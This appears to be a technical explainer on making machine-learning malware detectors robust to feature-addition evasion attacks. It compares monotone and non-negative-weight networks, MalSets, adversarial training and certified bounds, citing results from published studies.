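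Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024), in *R+R*, list duplicates, poor tuning and random starting weights in networks as common reasons why results on DREBIN are hard to reproduce. The 2016 experiment is open to all three objections. Rerunning it on the same collection, with duplicates removed, apps ordered by date and several training runs per condition, would take few resources and would show whether the reported drop still appears.

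## What can be proved about detectors when attackers only add features

The misclassification rate measured with one attack is a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve. A proof can give an upper bound. If attackers only add features, some detector structures make every such attack fail, whatever the attacker knows and however many features they add. These detectors are usually less accurate on unaltered apps, with losses ranging from slight to severe.

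### Signed evidence in DeepDrebin's first layer

The first layer of DeepDrebin multiplies an app's vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. Since *x* contains only zeros and ones, the product is a sum over the set *S* of features that the app has:

$$Wx=\sum_{s\in S} w_s$$

Each *w*ₛ is a list of 200 learned numbers, one per hidden unit. Herzog and colleagues rewrote trained DeepDrebin networks as a table of these lists followed by a sum and got exactly the same results.

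A neural network's weights can be negative, so an added feature can offset what the malicious features contributed. Herzog and colleagues sorted the hidden units by whether they raise or lower the malware score on average, then ran APG, the white-box attack that transplants benign code. After the attack, the share of cases in which score-raising units were active fell from 28% to 13%, while the share for score-lowering units rose from 18% to 29%. All 109 apps in this test that the network had detected before the attack evaded it afterwards.

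Retraining on attacked apps changes the network's weights but does not restrict their signs. The benign apps in each batch even train the network to treat common benign features as evidence that an app is not malicious. An attacker may need to add different features, or more of them, but added features can still lower the malware score. During three years of monthly retraining on attacked apps, APG still got about half of the detected malware past DeepDrebin.

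Even if a linear detector has negative weights, some malicious apps cannot evade it when the attacker can add only a limited number of features. Suppose an app scores 4 points above the detector's threshold, and the 20 additions that lower its score the most lower it by 3 points in total. No attack limited to 20 added features can then succeed, although one allowed 100 might.

### Monotone detectors

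*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) proposed detectors whose score can never fall when features are added. For feature vectors *x* and *x*′, *x* ≤ *x*′ means that *x*′ has every feature of *x*, and possibly more. A detector *f* is monotone if *x* ≤ *x*′ always implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′).

The proof that additions cannot defeat it is short. Let the detector flag an app when its score is at least τ, and let *x* be a malicious app that it flags. An attack that only adds features produces some *x*′ with *x* ≤ *x*′, so

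$$f(x')\;\ge\; f(x)\;\ge\;\tau$$

and the detector flags the altered app too. The argument does not depend on how the attacker searches. It also covers working apps as well as vectors. Transplanted code often brings unplanned features with it, but as long as it removes none, *x* ≤ *x*′ still holds.

A neural network is monotone if all its weights are zero or positive. Adding features to an app then never lowers the sum that a hidden unit computes, and the ReLU never turns a larger sum into a smaller output. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. The biases can have any sign because they do not depend on the app.

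The network also needs a single output. The 2016 network has separate benign and malicious scores, and even with non-negative weights, an added feature could raise the benign score more than the malicious one. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces the softmax with one sigmoid output, which turns a malware score into a probability.

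### The toy network without negative weights

The small network that illustrated the 2016 attack classed an app as malware when this score was above zero:

$$g = 0.4 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.2-1.5a-0.4b) - 0.9c - 0.5d$$

The attack evaded the detector by adding *a* and *c*. Setting the four negative weights to zero keeps *g* at 0.4 + 2 × 1.2 = 2.8 whatever the attacker adds.

The drawback shows up in two more apps. One is malicious with none of the four features, and the other is benign with *a* and *c*. Both contribute 0.4 to the hidden unit instead of 1.2.

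| App | Original score | Negative weights removed | Constant also lowered to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Weaker malware | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Benign app with *a* and *c* | −0.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The original network classifies all three correctly. Without negative weights, it raises a false alarm on the benign app. Lowering the constant prevents the false alarm but makes the network miss the weaker malware.

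If the benign app has every feature of the weaker malware, a monotone detector must score the app at least as high as the malware, whatever weights it uses. Herzog and colleagues found that 32% of the malware in their 2021–2024 collection has this problem when the detector uses a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 strings. The share falls to 14% with 100,000 strings and to 3% when the detector can use every string.

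### In what sense monotonicity is necessary

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call a detector robust if no series of permitted changes can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. They show that, conversely, any robust detector can be rewritten as a remapping of the features followed by a monotone function.

A robust detector's score does not have to be monotone in the original features. If an addition lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the verdict stays the same. The proof by Gimenez and colleagues assumes that permitted changes never lower the score, which is stricter than their definition of robustness.

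Monotonicity of the verdict, unlike monotonicity of the score, is both necessary and sufficient for complete robustness when attackers can add any features without limit. Let the verdict be 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Robustness and monotonicity of the verdict then both mean that adding features never changes a 1 to a 0.

Monotonicity is no longer necessary for robustness when the number of additions is limited. The linear detector in the earlier example has negative weights, but the app 4 points above its threshold is still safe from 20 additions. The result also doesn't show how to build a robust detector, because the remapping in the proof ranks vectors by the scores of a detector that is already robust.

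### Non-negative weights on the 2016 network

Kouzemtchenko tested the idea on a replica of the DREBIN network, using the attack by Grosse and colleagues. Without a defence, the attack got 96.7% of the detected malware past the replica, compared with the 63.08% reported in 2016. With non-negative weights and a single output, the attack's success rate was zero, as the proof implies.

The constraint reduced accuracy only slightly. The false negative rate was 6.29% with and without it, while the false positive rate rose from 0.21% to 0.75%. Across all 123,453 benign apps, that would mean about 930 false alarms instead of about 260. Under attack, the undefended replica missed about 97% of malware and the constrained one missed 6.29%, including the malware each missed before the attack.

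Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights during training instead of forbidding them, hoping to regain accuracy. After attackers added features, 18.86% of the malware detected by the best such network evaded it. On unaltered apps, this network also produced more false positives and more false negatives than the constrained one.

In the same study, versions of the replica trained with defensive distillation had misclassification rates of only 3.4% to 6.8%. But when Kouzemtchenko tested a network distilled at a temperature of 100 on attacked samples made for the undefended network, 95.3% evaded it, which points to gradient masking.

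Kouzemtchenko lists false negative rates of 14% to 15% for the 2016 distilled networks, apparently read from the published chart. The study lists a misclassification rate of 37% for the distilled network with a malware ratio of 0.4. If the false negative rates are right, that network missed about 46% of all malware under the original attack, compared with 67% before distillation. Distillation then did help against that attack, but the replica's results are good reason to doubt that the improvement would have held against transferred samples.

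### The price in larger tests

Incer and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on Windows programs from a collection of more than 1.1 million. For their main comparison, they trained on earlier scans and tested on later ones. Before training, they sorted the features by how an attacker could easily change them. For instance, an attacker can easily import an extra library but can't easily remove one that the malware uses. They dropped the features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, which left about 100,000 of 200,000.

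The ordinary detector caught 74.6% of the malware on average at a false positive rate of 0.9%, and the monotone one caught 61.9% at 1.0%. Incer and colleagues describe this drop of about 13 points as the detection given up for security, but part of it comes from the monotone detector using fewer features. By these figures, the monotone detector catches more malware overall once attacks hide more than 17% of the malware that the ordinary detector would otherwise catch.

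A monotone detector can still use evidence that a program is benign if attackers cannot obtain that evidence. Incer and colleagues included a feature that is 1 when a program lacks a particular trusted company's digital signature. An attacker can remove a signature but should not be able to forge one. However, Microsoft reports that some malware families carry trusted certificates, often obtained by impersonating real businesses. The guarantee fails for any feature that attackers can change in the direction assumed to be difficult.

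Combining both kinds of detector recovers most of the loss. Incer and colleagues flagged a program if either an ordinary or a monotone detector did, with stricter thresholds to keep false positives near 1%. The pair caught 73% of the malware. The monotone detector caught 56%, which attackers cannot hide by adding features, though they could still try to hide the other 17%. Microsoft has run monotone models alongside its ordinary ones since late 2018. It says one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that its other models miss.

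Herzog and colleagues measured a much larger loss in performance for DeepDrebin on recent Android apps. The table shows their results with monthly retraining on unaltered apps.

| Detector | Constraint | F1 without attack | Evasion by APG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | none | 37.5% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | non-negative output layer | 17.5% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin+ | all weights non-negative | 13.1% | 0% |
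| DREBIN (linear) | none | 30.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN (linear) | all weights non-negative | 23.6% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | none | 38.1% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | monotone | 23.9% | 0% |
| MalSets | none | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | non-negative output layer | 38.4% | 0% |

Constraining only DeepDrebin's output layer to non-negative weights lowers F1 by 20 points. It brings no benefit because added features can still lower the activations of the hidden units that feed the output layer. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports a similar result for a malware detector made of two connected networks. The detector fully resisted injected benign code only when both networks had non-negative weights.

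Under attack, DeepDrebin+ had an F1 score of only 13.1% despite its guarantee, while the unconstrained network still reached more than 17% after monthly retraining on attacked apps.

Performance probably fell much less in Kouzemtchenko's test because the replica used all 545,333 features and took its apps from the DREBIN collection. Much of that malware is closely related, so a network can rely less on evidence that an app is benign. Enlarging the vocabulary from 10,000 to 100,000 strings also helped on the recent apps, but only a little, raising the F1 of DeepDrebin+ to 16.7%.

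### How MalSets reduces the price

MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues designed, avoids summing signed evidence. It processes an app in four steps:

1. A general text encoder turns each feature string into a list of 3,072 numbers, including strings that first appeared after training.
2. A small network turns each list into 200 non-negative numbers. It looks at one feature at a time, so its weights can have any sign.
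3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest number produced by any feature in the app.
4. An output layer with non-negative weights combines these 200 maxima into a malware score.

Adding a feature can never lower a maximum, so the score is monotone even though only the output layer's weights are constrained. Without an attack, MalSets scored slightly higher than ordinary DeepDrebin but almost 10 points lower than the same design with an unconstrained output layer.

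Taking the maximum accounts for only a small part of MalSets' advantage over DeepDrebin+. A version that adds up the non-negative numbers instead is also monotone and reached an F1 of 36.3%. Opening the vocabulary gained 3.4 points. Much of the rest may come from more flexible processing of each feature and from different training settings. With DeepDrebin's settings, MalSets lost 11 points of F1 on the apps from early 2022.

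### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only to malware that the detector catches before the attack. Even with an evasion rate of zero, the share of missed malware equals the false negative rate before the attack, which can still be high. Monotonicity alone also doesn't make a detector useful, because a detector that flags every app or no apps is monotone.

The proof also requires that the attacker's edits never lower a feature. Fleshman and colleagues restricted MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs, to non-negative weights. The share of files that evaded detection through appended bytes fell from 95.4% to 0.6%, and accuracy on unaltered files fell from 94.1% to 89.4%. The remaining evasions worked because the appended bytes replaced padding that the network had learned to treat as slightly malicious.

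Features that measure proportions cause the same problem, because adding some bytes lowers the share of others. Gimenez and colleagues tested a feature set that includes such proportions and found that a monotone network still detected 71.5% of the tested malware under eight attacks, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. DREBIN features only record whether a string is present, so adding material does not lower them.

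Attackers can also remove or disguise evidence. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) combine additions with obfuscation of API calls, app components, permissions and network addresses. They compare each altered app's runtime behaviour with the original's, and report high evasion rates against four detectors. The alterations also roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal. The monotone proof does not cover attacks that use obfuscation to hide a malicious feature from the extractor.

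### The case for adversarial training

Adversarial training lets a detector use benign evidence, and the attacked samples can include feature removals. In tests by Gimenez and colleagues, training boosted trees on 1,033 attacked samples raised the share of attacks they withstood from 75% to about 95%, without reducing their ability to rank malware above benign programs. The same attack software produced the training samples and the test attacks, so this result provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

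In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared the approaches on malicious PDF files, using networks with two layers of 200 units, like DeepDrebin's. They describe a PDF as a tree of objects and let the attacker insert or delete whole branches. The table gives the percentage of malicious test files for which they proved that no change of the given kind makes the network classify the file as benign.

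| Detector | False positives | One branch deleted | Two deleted | One inserted | Any insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 0.15% | 98.51 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotone trees | 1.78% | 7.67 | 0 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| Training on proved bounds | 1.89% | 99.03 | 58.58 | 99.00 | 88.99 |

Adversarial training improved protection against deletions with almost no increase in false alarms, but it gave no proven protection against insertions. A zero in the table means that protection was not proved for any file, though the network may still detect some files under attack. When Chen and colleagues ran a gradient attack that inserted content into one branch, the adversarially trained network still detected 84.6% of the files, while the ordinary network detected none.

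The same attack appeared to fail on 94.7% of files when it could insert anything anywhere. But an attacker with that freedom could also change just one branch, so the true figure is at most 84.6%. The attack therefore missed evasions for at least 10% of the files, an error that a proof would rule out.

The monotone trees have the opposite weakness, with strong guarantees against insertions and almost none against deletions. An attack that could both insert and delete features evaded them with every file by changing at most 15 features. But none of the rebuilt PDFs was still malicious, because the attack had deleted the exploit, so the low figures for deletions somewhat overstate the practical danger.

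The method in the last row of the table combines adversarial training with proof. Chen and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the worst-case loss, instead of estimating that loss with an attack, and trained the network to reduce the bound. If the bound is low enough for a malicious file, no permitted change can make the network classify the file as benign. This gave guarantees against both insertions and deletions, with about as many false alarms as the monotone trees. Unlike the guarantee from monotonicity, these guarantees have to be checked for each file.

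A similar bound could be computed for the 2016 attack. With 20 additions, the lowest sum a first-layer unit can reach is its current sum plus its 20 most negative weights among the absent manifest features. The 20 most positive weights give the highest sum, and both limits can be carried through the remaining layers. The bound would be pessimistic because it allows each of the 200 units its own worst 20 features, while a real attack must use the same 20 for all of them. But if the detector still flagged an app under this bound, no attack of that size on the app could succeed, not even one that a gradient search misses.
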